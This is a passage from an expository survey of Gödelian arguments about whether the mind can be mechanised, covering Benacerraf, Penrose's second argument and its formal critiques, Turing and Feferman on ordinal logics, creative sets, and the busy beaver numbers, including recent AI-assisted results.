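- I can prove that W includes elementary arithmetic.
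- I can prove that everything W proves belongs to my output.
- W proves everything in my output.

My output contains only truths, so it is consistent, and I have just proved that it is. By the second condition I can also prove that W is consistent. Using the first condition, I can express this in arithmetic as Con(W), so Con(W) belongs to my output. By the third condition W proves Con(W). The second incompleteness theorem then implies that W is inconsistent. Since everything W proves belongs to my output, my output is inconsistent too, which contradicts the first step.

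At least one of the three conditions must therefore be false, but mechanism requires only the third. A machine may prove everything I can, even if I cannot prove that everything it proves is within my powers. Benacerraf concludes that I may be a Turing machine with a program too complex for me to discover. He stresses that applying Gödel's construction requires knowing the machine's program, and someone who watches a sealed box print theorems may be unable to work out its program.

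He also draws a stronger conclusion. Even if someone gave me a readable copy of my own program, without telling me whose it was, I could not prove both that it includes arithmetic and that I can prove everything it proves. On this view, Gödel's theorems limit what I can know about myself, but they do not prove that I am not a machine.

Lucas answers that a mechanist who never specifies the machine has made no claim worth holding. He thinks the only threat would be a program that someone could in principle know and use to predict his actions. But a general claim can be true and important even if nobody can give a specific example. A person has a definite number of hairs even if no one can count them, and evidence about how neurons work could support mechanism before anyone wrote out a program for a brain.

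Lucas makes a second, more technical charge, that Benacerraf's position is omega-inconsistent. He says the mechanist claims that he is some machine, while for each particular machine there is an argument that he is not it. This would be a serious fault if those arguments existed, but each requires Lucas to prove that he can prove everything the machine can prove. Lucas says he can check this once the mechanist names a machine. Benacerraf has given a reason to doubt that he can check it for the machine he actually is, which is the only case that matters.

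Benacerraf was not sure of his own result either. In an appendix he points out that the principle "whatever I can prove is true" leads to a contradiction by itself. Let K be the sentence "I cannot prove K". If I can prove K, then by the principle K is true, so I cannot prove it. Therefore I cannot prove K. But that is K itself, so I have now proved K from the principle, which is a contradiction. The derivation does not involve Turing machines. Anyone who reasons about everything a mind can prove, including Lucas, needs an account of proof that avoids this paradox.

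### Whiteley's sentence

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley published a short reply to Lucas under the same main title, *Minds, Machines and Godel*. He thought Lucas was trying to settle whether mechanism is true by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", though he did not himself claim that it is true. His best-known counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he denies that he can consistently assert what he is asserting. If he stays consistent and keeps silent, the sentence is true, everyone else can assert it, and a simple machine can print it.

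Defenders of Lucas reply that he can take an outside view of the sentence, understand why he cannot assert it, and so recognise its truth. That seems to describe correctly what happens when one thinks about the sentence. But if recognising a truth without asserting it counts as success for Lucas, it should also count for Maud, because she can go through Gödel's reasoning about her own system without adding the result to her theorems.

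The comparison with Gödel is not exact, because U is a statement about numbers with a precise meaning, whereas "consistently assert" is a loose everyday phrase. Whiteley's sentence also does not refute Lucas's logic, since if Lucas's neighbour can assert a truth that Lucas cannot, the two do differ. But it does weaken Lucas's further claim that a conscious mind "has no Achilles' heel" because it can reflect on itself. Lucas has at least one such weakness, which is not evidence either way about whether he is a machine.

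### Turing on fallibility

Turing considered this kind of argument before Lucas made it. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). In his 1950 paper he added that people often give wrong answers, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine gives one.

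The argument from Gödel's theorem needs a machine that makes no mistakes. If a machine sometimes prints falsehoods, its Gödel sentence may be one of them, so an observer cannot infer that the sentence is true. Lucas replies that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's results, since only a fundamentally inconsistent one would escape. The theorem would then apply to the corrected output if a program can list exactly the statements that survive correction. Such a program is not guaranteed to exist for a machine that may revise any answer later.

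Turing's reply concedes that any machine with a guarantee against error must leave some arithmetical questions unanswered. Without the guarantee, a machine can answer more questions, but it cannot get them all right, because no total procedure solves the halting problem, whether it reaches its answers by proof, by experience or by guessing. The reply removes one reason to think that a machine cannot be intelligent, but it gives no positive reason to think that one can.

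## Penrose's second argument and its tests in formal logic

Lucas's argument requires knowing outright that a formal system is consistent. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues for the same conclusion in a way that seems to require much less. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he supposes that some formal system contains every method of proof available to humans and works out what would follow. He concludes that no such system exists, and therefore that human mathematical understanding exceeds every program.

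Nine commentators discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*. In his reply, Penrose (1996) complained that only one of them, the philosopher David Chalmers, had dealt with this new argument. The others concentrated on an earlier part of the book that is closer to Lucas's argument.

### Axioms and rules that we could check

In that earlier part, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they could know to be sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) accepts this conclusion because a mechanist should expect it. If a sound system F captures our reasoning, then neither F nor we can prove that F is consistent.

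Penrose next has to show that we could recognise F as sound if we saw it. He argues that F consists of axioms and rules, that we would see each axiom to be true, and that we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers objects that a program simulating a whole brain has no axioms or rules. Logicians can always convert its output into a system that has them, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they are valid. Penrose answers that he never called such an unrecognisable algorithm logically impossible and meant only to show how far-fetched it would be.

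### The argument in steps

The new argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Let "I am F" be short for "F contains exactly the humanly accessible methods of mathematical proof", and let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. "I am F" is true on the same supposition. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound.
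4. By Gödel's first theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is then true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established a conditional: if I am F, then G(F′) is true. I did so by mathematical reasoning, so if I am F, then F proves this conditional too.
6. F′ includes everything in F and has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F. The reasoning works for any formal system, so I am none of them.

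Putnam objected that Lucas could establish only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and that a machine can establish the same conditional. Penrose uses this point in his own argument. The conditional has to be among F's theorems, and F′ adds the missing condition as an axiom. He also infers that F is sound from his own soundness and the supposition that he is F, without having to study F.

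Chalmers states the argument with the stronger supposition "I *know* that I am F", so he reaches the weaker conclusion that nobody could know which formal system they are. Even this would be a problem for mechanists, since it would rule out discovering empirically that a particular program captures a person's reasoning. Penrose insists that the supposition "I am F" is enough. He concludes that he is not identical to any formal system that people could come to know, whether or not they believed it was theirs.

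### The same contradiction without a machine

What remains open to attack is the premise in step 2, that my methods of proof are sound. Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, shows that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction by itself. Take any reasoner, machine or not, that can do elementary arithmetic and can talk about its own beliefs by means of their Gödel numbers. He makes four assumptions:

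- If the reasoner can assert something with certainty, it can also assert that it believes it.
- It knows that it draws simple inferences: if it believes A and believes "if A then C", it believes C.
- It knows that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It asserts with certainty that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence N equivalent to "I do not believe N". If the reasoner believed N, it would believe that it believes N. It would also infer from N that it does not believe N, so its beliefs would be contradictory. The reasoner can follow this argument, so it knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe N. Since it is certain that they are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe N, which is equivalent to N. It therefore believes N, and its beliefs are contradictory.

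This derivation does not involve a program, so it also applies to a mind with an oracle for the halting problem, if that mind meets the four conditions. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but cannot be unassailably certain of it. One could instead reject one of the other three assumptions, but they look harmless, and Chalmers thinks Penrose relies on them too. Benacerraf had noticed a related difficulty, that the principle "whatever I can prove is true" leads to a contradiction without any mention of Turing machines.

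### Penrose's restriction

Penrose finds it hard to believe that mathematicians cannot trust proof, since the purpose of a proof is to produce belief. He thinks the paradox arises because Chalmers lets the reasoner hold beliefs about anything. Penrose therefore restricts the word "sound" to what he calls *P-sentences*, statements that a particular Turing machine computation never halts. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to the P-sentence that a program searching for a counterexample never halts.

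He then imagines a being that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true. The being may privately think that it is always right, but it may assert only P-sentences. No program lists this being's beliefs, so the sentence N, which concerns those beliefs, is not a P-sentence. The being therefore never has to take a position on N and can trust itself without contradiction.

The example shows that the paradox depends on beliefs of unrestricted scope, but it gives no reason to think that people resemble this being, which can answer every case of the halting problem. The restriction to P-sentences also creates a problem for the argument, because step 5 requires F to prove a conditional beginning "if I am F", which is not a P-sentence. Penrose admits that one might worry about how a formal system could use "I am F", and refers to a longer treatment in the book, where imaginary robots assert P-sentences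 under hypotheses about how they were built.

The logician Solomon Feferman made a correction that bears on step 3, although his 1995 review, *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, did not take up the new argument. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says Penrose's reasoning does nothing to strengthen this view. One of the technical errors he lists is the claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when one adds its Gödel sentence. His counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem this system is consistent, although its extra axiom is false. If we add the true statement that the system is consistent, it follows that Peano arithmetic is consistent too, which contradicts the extra axiom.

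Adding a true axiom can make a consistent system inconsistent, but not if the system proves only truths. Feferman also points out that Penrose uses "sound" in two senses. Sometimes it means that all the arithmetical theorems are true, and sometimes only that the theorems that are P-sentences are true, which for these systems is the same as consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections but replied that the weaker sense is enough for his arguments, and Feferman agreed that the errors do not by themselves undermine the case. But Feferman's counterexample is sound in the weaker sense, and adding a true axiom still makes it inconsistent, so step 3 does not follow as it stands if "sound" has that sense. Penrose would have to make the further assumption that he can directly trust whatever he would conclude from "I am F".

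### Ideal mathematicians and unknown programs

Real mathematicians make mistakes, so Penrose lets "I" stand for an idealised mathematician whose errors have all been corrected. He grants that it may not seem unreasonable for actual mathematicians to be computational even if the ideal they aim at is not, but asks how a computational being could aim at such an ideal. Computability theory offers a simple answer, since it shows that machines can approach a standard no machine can fully meet. A program can guess that every other program runs for ever, keep running them all, and change its guess whenever one of them stops. Each guess is eventually right and stays right, even though no algorithm solves the halting problem.

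Penrose replies to those who think our algorithm may be unknowable that the process that produced it could still be known. Engineers who built a robot mathematician by training and artificial evolution would know the procedures they had used, even if they couldn't understand the finished robot. He argues that one could construct the robot's formal system from those procedures, and that the robot could then apply his argument to itself. But one can know how a reasoner was built without knowing that it is sound, and on Benacerraf's argument, even a reasoner with a readable copy of its own program might not be able to tell whether it is sound.

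He also doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm able to settle questions beyond standard set theory, since such questions did not affect our ancestors' survival. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. This is reasonable, but a mechanist can suppose that this capacity is itself computational, and Gödel's theorems do not favour either view of how it evolved.

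### Knowing that one is some machine

Penrose's debate with Chalmers leaves it unclear which assumptions about self-knowledge are safe. Logicians can test such assumptions by writing them as axioms and checking whether the axioms are consistent. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt did so with *epistemic arithmetic*, which adds a connective meaning "I know that" to the language of arithmetic. The usual axioms describe an ideal knower. It knows the logical consequences of what it knows, whatever it knows it knows that it knows, and everything it knows is true. It also knows that these principles hold.

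This knower is certain of its own truthfulness, yet Chalmers's contradiction doesn't arise. Chalmers can build N because his reasoner applies "believes" to the Gödel numbers of sentences. In epistemic arithmetic, "I know that" attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so the diagonal construction has no number to work on.

One can then add the claim that the knower is mechanical. This means that for each condition on numbers that the language can express, some program lists exactly the numbers that the knower knows to satisfy it. Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful knower could know both that it is truthful and that it is mechanical. In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2015) reports that Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in a 2000 paper, using sophisticated results about ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Alexander proves a weaker version by elementary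 methods.

Carlson's knower knows that it is *some* machine, but not which one. It is certain that it is truthful, so if it also knew its own program, it could infer that its system is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. Benacerraf had reached a similar conclusion informally.

Carlson's theorem shows that trusting oneself and believing oneself to be a machine are consistent on these axioms, so the axioms alone cannot refute mechanism. The theorem does not show that people are machines, or even that any such knower exists. To refute mechanism, Penrose needs stronger assumptions, and his argument contains one. "I am F" is a single statement about everything that F proves, including statements about what is true and what people can prove, whereas epistemic arithmetic can only treat the knower's knowledge of one condition at a time.

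### Gödel's disjunction as a theorem about sets

Reinhardt also gave an exact form to Gödel's disjunction, that either the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, restates this result of 1986 with a short proof. Consider the set of arithmetical statements that human minds can prove, and assume that all of them are true. Then at least one of the following holds:

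- For every program that lists only arithmetical truths, people can prove everything on its list and something more.
- There are arithmetical truths that people cannot prove.

If the second statement is false, people can prove every arithmetical truth. A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski implies that no program lists exactly the arithmetical truths. Every program that lists only truths therefore omits some that people can prove, so the first statement is true.

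The proof uses no fact about human minds. As Charlesworth notes, it works for any set of arithmetical truths. Even the set that contains only "1 + 1 = 2" satisfies the theorem, because it leaves out many truths. The disjunction therefore holds if people prove only truths, but for the same reason we cannot learn from it which half is true of us.

### Truth that applies to itself

The philosopher Peter Koellner examined whether Penrose's stronger assumptions could decide between the two halves. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), he takes the question to be whether an idealised human mind has the same mathematical output as some idealised finite machine. In the sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), he finds that Penrose's new argument needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences containing the word "true", and a notion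 of human provability that applies to sentences about human provability.

Such notions can lead to paradox because they allow sentences like "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. The traditional remedy is to sort sentences into levels and let a truth predicate apply only to lower levels. This blocks the paradox, but it also makes it impossible to state Penrose's claims about F′ in full. Koellner instead uses the system DTK, which has a self-applicable truth predicate but distinguishes *determinate* sentences, for which truth behaves normally, from indeterminate ones such as the paradoxical one above. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half of it.

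Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, describe Koellner's objection to two steps in the argument. In one step, Penrose infers that a sentence he has derived is true. In the other, he infers that people can prove a sentence he has derived. Koellner holds that both sentences are indeterminate, so neither step is allowed. Corradini and Galvan reply that one can interpret the sentences as concerning only arithmetical formulas, which makes both steps legitimate. This reading resembles Penrose's own restriction to P-sentences and suggests that the restriction was sensible. Even with this repair, they find the argument partly inconclusive.

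Johannes Stern reaches a harsher verdict in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*. He shows that no consistent theory of truth and human provability can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He also constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy does produce a valid argument against mechanism, but he finds this argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. In a 2006 abstract included in Chalmers and Bourget's bibliography *Godelian arguments*, the logician Per Lindström had already written that people commonly agree that the new argument is inconclusive, but that it is less clear exactly why.

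These results don't support mechanism either. They show that one can trust one's own reasoning in ways that are consistent with being a machine, and that the stronger self-trust Penrose needs tends to produce paradoxes whether or not one is a machine. New principles about truth and provability could still decide the matter, but they would need a justification beyond being consistent.

### A revival and a weaker limit

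Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of Human Intelligence*, tries to rescue the anti-mechanist conclusion using only Turing machines. He begins with a version of the argument that fails for much the same reason Putnam gave against Lucas. In it, an experimenter tells a man that a certain program computes all his statements. The man cannot assert the program's Gödel sentence, because he does not know that the experimenter is right. The natural repair is to ask what he would assert on the assumption that the program computes his statements, which is Penrose's conditional again.

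Savelyev replaces the Gödel sentence with a simpler statement about Turing machines and requires less of the person than Penrose requires of his idealised mathematician, since the person need not be right about everything. The theorem is that at least some human being, as part of a certain simple physical system, cannot be both computable and sound in a specific, limited sense. A mechanist can still accept the theorem and infer that people lack this kind of soundness. To rule out that reply, someone would have to show that the person meets the soundness condition in every case it covers, which a finite number of correct answers cannot do.

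Charlesworth, by contrast, drops the assumption of soundness altogether because he thinks it conflicts with what psychologists observe. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, for example, a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent. Penrose's argument is about an ideal mathematician, so this doesn't refute it, but it means his conclusion would not automatically apply to real mathematicians.

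Charlesworth's theorem applies to anything whose inputs and outputs can be written as numbers, including a person who thinks that 18 + 25 = 43 is false, or a rock that never answers. For any such thing, either no Turing machine can simulate its answers, or it cannot correctly answer a particular halting question. The question must offer two options, "this program halts" and "this program never halts", and only the first answer given counts, because otherwise someone who called every statement true would accept every true one.

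The proof uses the same trick as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If a program simulates a person's answers, we can write a second program that runs the simulation on the question of whether this second program will halt, and then does the opposite of the answer. The simulation gives a wrong answer or none, and so does the person. We can also construct the question mechanically from the simulating program.

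This limit is much weaker than the one Lucas and Penrose wanted. It does not decide whether people are computable, and it depends on how the question is written, since the same person might answer correctly if the program appeared under a different code number. A question that contains a simulation of a person's entire mind would also probably be too long for that person to read, so it would be no surprise if they failed to answer it. A friend might answer it correctly, but Charlesworth's theorem also covers groups. If a program could simulate the pair's joint answers, there would be another question that they could not answer correctly together.

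## Whether the step beyond a system can itself be mechanised

If a formal system T proves only truths, adding its consistency statement Con(T) as an axiom gives a stronger system that also proves only truths but still cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas and a mechanist could repeat this step for ever, so it matters how much of the process a program can carry out alone. Turing studied this question in 1939.

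### Past the first infinite stage

Let T(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let T(n + 1) be T(n) with the extra axiom Con(T(n)). A short program can list the axioms of any T(n). It starts with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, adds Con(T(0)), uses the longer list to write Con(T(1)), and continues until it has added n statements.

The program can also go through every n in turn and list all these axioms together, which gives a system T(ω) that contains all the finite stages. A proof in T(ω) uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T(n), and T(ω) therefore proves only truths. But because a program lists its axioms, Gödel's second theorem applies to T(ω) too. Adding Con(T(ω)) gives T(ω + 1), and the process continues.

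The labels are *ordinals*, which describe the shapes of orderings in which every descent ends after finitely many steps. The usual order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on has the shape ω. Moving 0 to the end gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, then 0, which has the shape ω + 1. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives ω + ω, or ω·2. Larger ordinals include ω·3, ω², ω³ and ω^ω.

A program cannot store an infinite ordering, so it needs a finite description of one, called an *ordinal notation*. For the even numbers followed by the odd ones, the notation can be a program that compares any two numbers, first by whether they are even and then by size. With this notation, another program can list the axioms of every stage up to T(ω·2). Many programs describe the same ordinal, and a system's theorems can depend on which one we use.

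### Turing's ordinal logics

Turing called such growing families of systems *ordinal logics*. He proved that for every true statement that a particular computation never halts, there is a notation for ω + 1 with which the system proves that statement (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, *Feferman's completeness theorem*, 2024). Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to a statement of this kind, so if it is true, some system one step after the first infinite stage proves it. This looks like a way round Gödel's theorem.

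The proof depends on an odd description of ω. Consider a program that lists the stages T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, but first checks, before each one, whether the next even number is the sum of two primes. Let E be the system that combines everything the program lists, and let E⁺ be E with the extra axiom Con(E). If a check ever fails, the program adds E⁺ to its list. (A theorem of Kleene's allows a program to refer to its own text, as this one has to.) We can now prove Goldbach's conjecture in E⁺:

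1. Suppose the conjecture is false.
2. Then a check fails at some point, so E includes all the axioms of E⁺, and one of these is Con(E).
3. E therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem E is inconsistent.
4. But Con(E) is an axiom of E⁺. This is a contradiction, so the conjecture is true.

The proof uses no facts about prime numbers, and E⁺ would contain it even if the conjecture were false. In that case E would be inconsistent, and the program would not be a description of ω. So before we can trust the proof, we need to know that the checks never fail, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Pakhomov and colleagues make the same point about Turing's method in general, that we can recognise the odd definition as a definition of the natural system only if we already know the sentence is true.

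No single notation works for all true statements of this kind. If one did, a program could list the theorems of a consistent system that proved them all, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that his method would reach every truth of arithmetic, including more complicated ones such as the twin prime conjecture (for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two), if it is true. At each stage, Turing added *local reflection*, which has a separate axiom for each sentence: if the system proves the sentence, then the sentence is true. Con(T) follows from the axiom for 0 = 1.

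In 1962 Feferman refuted Turing's conjecture but proved that it holds for a stronger principle, *uniform reflection*. For each formula with a variable, this principle adds the axiom that, for every number n, if the system proves the formula for n, then the formula is true of n. Repeating this along suitable notations yields every truth of arithmetic. Pakhomov and colleagues also worked out how many repetitions are needed. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is true, repeating the step along some ordering of the shape ω + 1 is enough to prove it.

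Their new proof of Feferman's theorem also shows where the information comes from. For any arithmetical sentence, they construct a program that describes an ordering of numbers. This ordering has no endless descending sequence exactly when the sentence is true. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering gives a proof of the sentence, but we can use the ordering safely only if we know that it has no such sequence, which amounts to knowing that the sentence is true.

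According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman proved that there are paths through the notations along which uniform reflection yields every arithmetical truth. Such a path would settle the choice of notations in advance, but none has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that ...", even though definitions of this form can describe far more than any program can list. The paper concludes, as Feferman had stressed, that these results have limited significance for what anyone can come to know.

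A program can still reliably carry out a long stretch of the process. If it uses an ordinary notation for the ordinals below ω^ω, for example, mathematicians can check that the notation has no hidden oddities, and every stage proves only truths. To go beyond the ordinals this notation names, the program needs another notation, and no algorithm can tell, for every proposed notation, whether it is good.

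### Running out of names

The British statistician I. J. Good used this against Lucas in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967). Once the machine adds consistency statements by itself, Lucas has to name an ordinal beyond all the ones it uses to outdo it. Douglas Hofstadter developed the point in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), drawing on Church and Kleene's proof that no mechanical system of notation names every ordinal that some program can describe. Naming larger ordinals therefore keeps requiring new kinds of notation, and Hofstadter argued that a person, too, will at some point be unable to see how to continue.

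Lucas's game requires him to beat only the machine in front of him, but to do so he must see that its system proves only truths. If the machine uses an ordering so complicated that he cannot tell whether it contains an infinite descending sequence, he has no grounds for asserting the next consistency statement.

This doesn't show that people are machines. Mathematicians have repeatedly found better notations, and nobody has identified a last one. But the transcendence claim requires a reasoner who can always continue, and people have found only finitely many notations so far.

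### Post's creative sets

A set of numbers is *productive* if an algorithm can take any program that lists only members of the set and find a member the program leaves out. A set is *creative* if some program lists it and the numbers outside it form a productive set. According to an essay in Against Professional Philosophy, Post introduced creative sets in 1944, and J. Dekker introduced the term "productive" in 1955.

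The programs that halt when given their own number form a creative set. A program can list them by running every program on its own number, side by side, and printing the number of each one that stops. The programs outside the set form a productive set. To show this, we start with any program L that lists only programs that run for ever on their own number. We then write a program q that takes a number x, runs L, and stops as soon as x appears on the list.

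If q halted on its own number, that number would be on L's list. But L lists only programs that run for ever on their own number, so this is impossible. So q runs for ever on its own number, and q's number is the member missing from L's list. A machine can write q as soon as it has L.

The true sentences of arithmetic are productive too. Given a program that lists only truths, an algorithm can write down a Gödel sentence that is true and not on the list. Post concluded that "The Logical Process is Essentially Creative" (quoted in Ammon 2009, *Beyond Turing Machines*). This is fair if "creative" means that no program lists all the truths and that every list of truths can be extended. But as Webb's dilemma implies, finding the extension is not a sign of an ability that machines lack, because an algorithm can do it.

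The algorithm also does not guarantee that L's list is correct. If L wrongly includes a program that halts on its own number, q's number may already be on the list. A reasoner who wants to go beyond every program must therefore know which programs list only members of the set, which is the same gap Putnam found in Lucas's argument.

### Ammon's existence principle

Kurt Ammon argues that reasoning is creative in a way no program can match. In his 2009 paper, he argues that anyone who understands the diagonal proof can construct a computable function that a given machine leaves out, so no machine fixed in advance is a model of such a reasoner. In *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes* (2016), he turns this argument into a theorem about what he calls *creative systems*.

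A creative system follows the rule of applying the missing-member algorithm to every program that exists. "Exists" here means that the program is physically present and the system perceives it, for instance through a camera. According to the theorem, if such a system produces only members of a productive set, no program produces the same output. If one did, the system would perceive it and produce a member that the program leaves out, so their outputs would differ.

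The proof assumes that the system would encounter any program that matched it. But a program can exist mathematically without anyone having written it down, and it can match everything the system ever produces if the system never encounters it. Similarly, if a program reads a number and prints the next one, any prediction of its output that someone types in will be wrong. Yet the program has only one line, and an observer who keeps the prediction private can easily get it right.

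The theorem also requires that everything the system produces belong to the productive set. One of Ammon's examples is the set of programs that always give an answer, and no algorithm can check whether a program lists only members of that set. If the system applies its rule to a faulty list, the result may not be a member, and the theorem no longer covers the system. In the 2009 paper, Ammon describes creative systems as "necessarily empirical and fallible". That sounds realistic, but a fallible system is not guaranteed to meet the theorem's condition.

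Ammon also holds that a program cannot refer to itself as a whole, and so cannot apply the missing-member algorithm to its own number. But by Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own text and use it in any calculation. It cannot, however, add the resulting member to its own list and still list only members of the set. Chalmers's paradox about being certain of one's own consistency sets a similar limit on reasoners that are not machines.

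To support his view, Ammon quotes Gödel's criticism that Turing overlooked that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". Gödel thought that the number of the mind's distinguishable states might therefore grow without limit. Ammon adds that repeated use of his rule produces programs with more and more states. But a program with a fixed number of states can also write ever larger programs, just as a short program lists the ever larger systems T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on. Ammon's argument would work only if the growth followed no computable rule, and Gödel merely suggested that there may be a systematic but non-mechanical method for producing such growth.

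Some of Ammon's own work suggests that a machine can even discover the step beyond a system. He reports that a program built from simple heuristics produced the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that he published in 1993.

### Keller's vacuum cleaner

Andreas Keller, who credits many of his ideas to Ammon, argues in *Creativistic Philosophy* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) that an algorithm with the diagonal step built in covers more than before but remains incomplete, like any patched recipe. He compares it to a vacuum cleaner, which can clean a whole apartment but not its own inside.

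The comparison is apt, but it doesn't favour people over machines, because a second vacuum cleaner can clean the inside of the first. The diagonal claim is that each algorithm leaves something for another to do. Keller draws the stronger conclusion that people exceed all algorithms. In his earlier essay, he supports it by pointing out that people do mathematics and write programs, although no general algorithm exists for either. But people don't have a general method for them either. They prove some theorems and leave many conjectures open, and algorithms can also succeed in some cases and fail in others.

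Keller does not think general intelligence has to be biological. He suggests that engineers might build it by letting a separate physical process trigger the diagonal step at moments the main program does not control. He expects such a system to be slow and error-prone, because it could not rely on known patterns to shorten its search. But if the separate process is computable, one larger program can simulate the whole arrangement, and the diagonal step applies to that program too.

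### The busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a function that lets us follow people's progress on an uncomputable problem one value at a time. Some Turing machines with n states and the two symbols 0 and 1 halt when started on a tape filled with 0s, and the rest run for ever. The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

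No program computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could find out whether a machine with n states halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine that hasn't stopped by then never will. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a tape of 0s, and that problem is unsolvable. For any particular n, though, BB(n) is just a whole number, so some program prints it.

The first four values of BB are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online group, the bbchallenge Collaboration, proved that no halting five-state machine runs longer, so BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

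There are about 16.7 trillion machines with five states. The proof fills in a machine's rules only when the machine reaches them and skips copies that differ only in the names of their states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. Programs called *deciders* then try to determine whether each one halts.

Most of these deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting situation, contains no halting situation, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set never halts, just as a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, because each of its moves leads to another white square.

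None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, did not fit any known category. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that it never halts. A contributor known as mxdys then adapted this proof and assembled the full proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The whole check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

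People invented the methods, and programs ran them on a scale no person could manage. No decider works for every machine, so each new class of difficult machines may need a new idea. This work looks much like patching a recipe, but it doesn't show whether the people who invent the patches are following a larger recipe.

### Six states

The value of BB(6) is unknown. Its lower bounds require a notation for towers of powers, in which 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys found a machine in June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. This number is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is a tower of eight tens.

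On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 undecided machines with six states, counting equivalent machines only once. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a sequence that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. Each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down to a whole number. Antihydra halts only if, at some point in the sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

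If we treat the sequence as random, the chance that this ever happens is a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point. Nobody has turned this estimate into a proof. Determining BB(6) requires solving this problem, which resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one.

Automated systems now contribute to this research. The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes one that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built on the language model Gemini. The system found compact rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and proved the rules correct in the proof checker Lean. It did not determine whether any of them halts.

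### A machine that set theory cannot settle

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A program can search through all the proofs in ZFC and stop if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because ZFC would then be proving its own consistency. If everything ZFC proves about arithmetic is also true, it cannot prove that the program halts either.

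In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a Turing machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists smaller record machines found since, with 748 states later that year and 432 in August 2025. Four more records followed in October 2026, and the smallest machine, announced by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October, has 215 states. Two of the October machines were found using ChatGPT. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states may be enough.

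ZFC therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215), or of BB(n) for any larger n. Every formal system that proves only truths has such a limit, though the number of states at which it begins may differ.

Peano arithmetic with the correct value of BB(215) as an extra axiom could prove that ZFC is consistent. The proof would show that the 215-state machine does not stop within that many steps, and so never stops. The correct number would contain the missing information, just as the correct notation does in Turing's and Feferman's theorems. But any other large number would look just as plausible to someone who could not check it.

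### Bringsjord's argument from human progress

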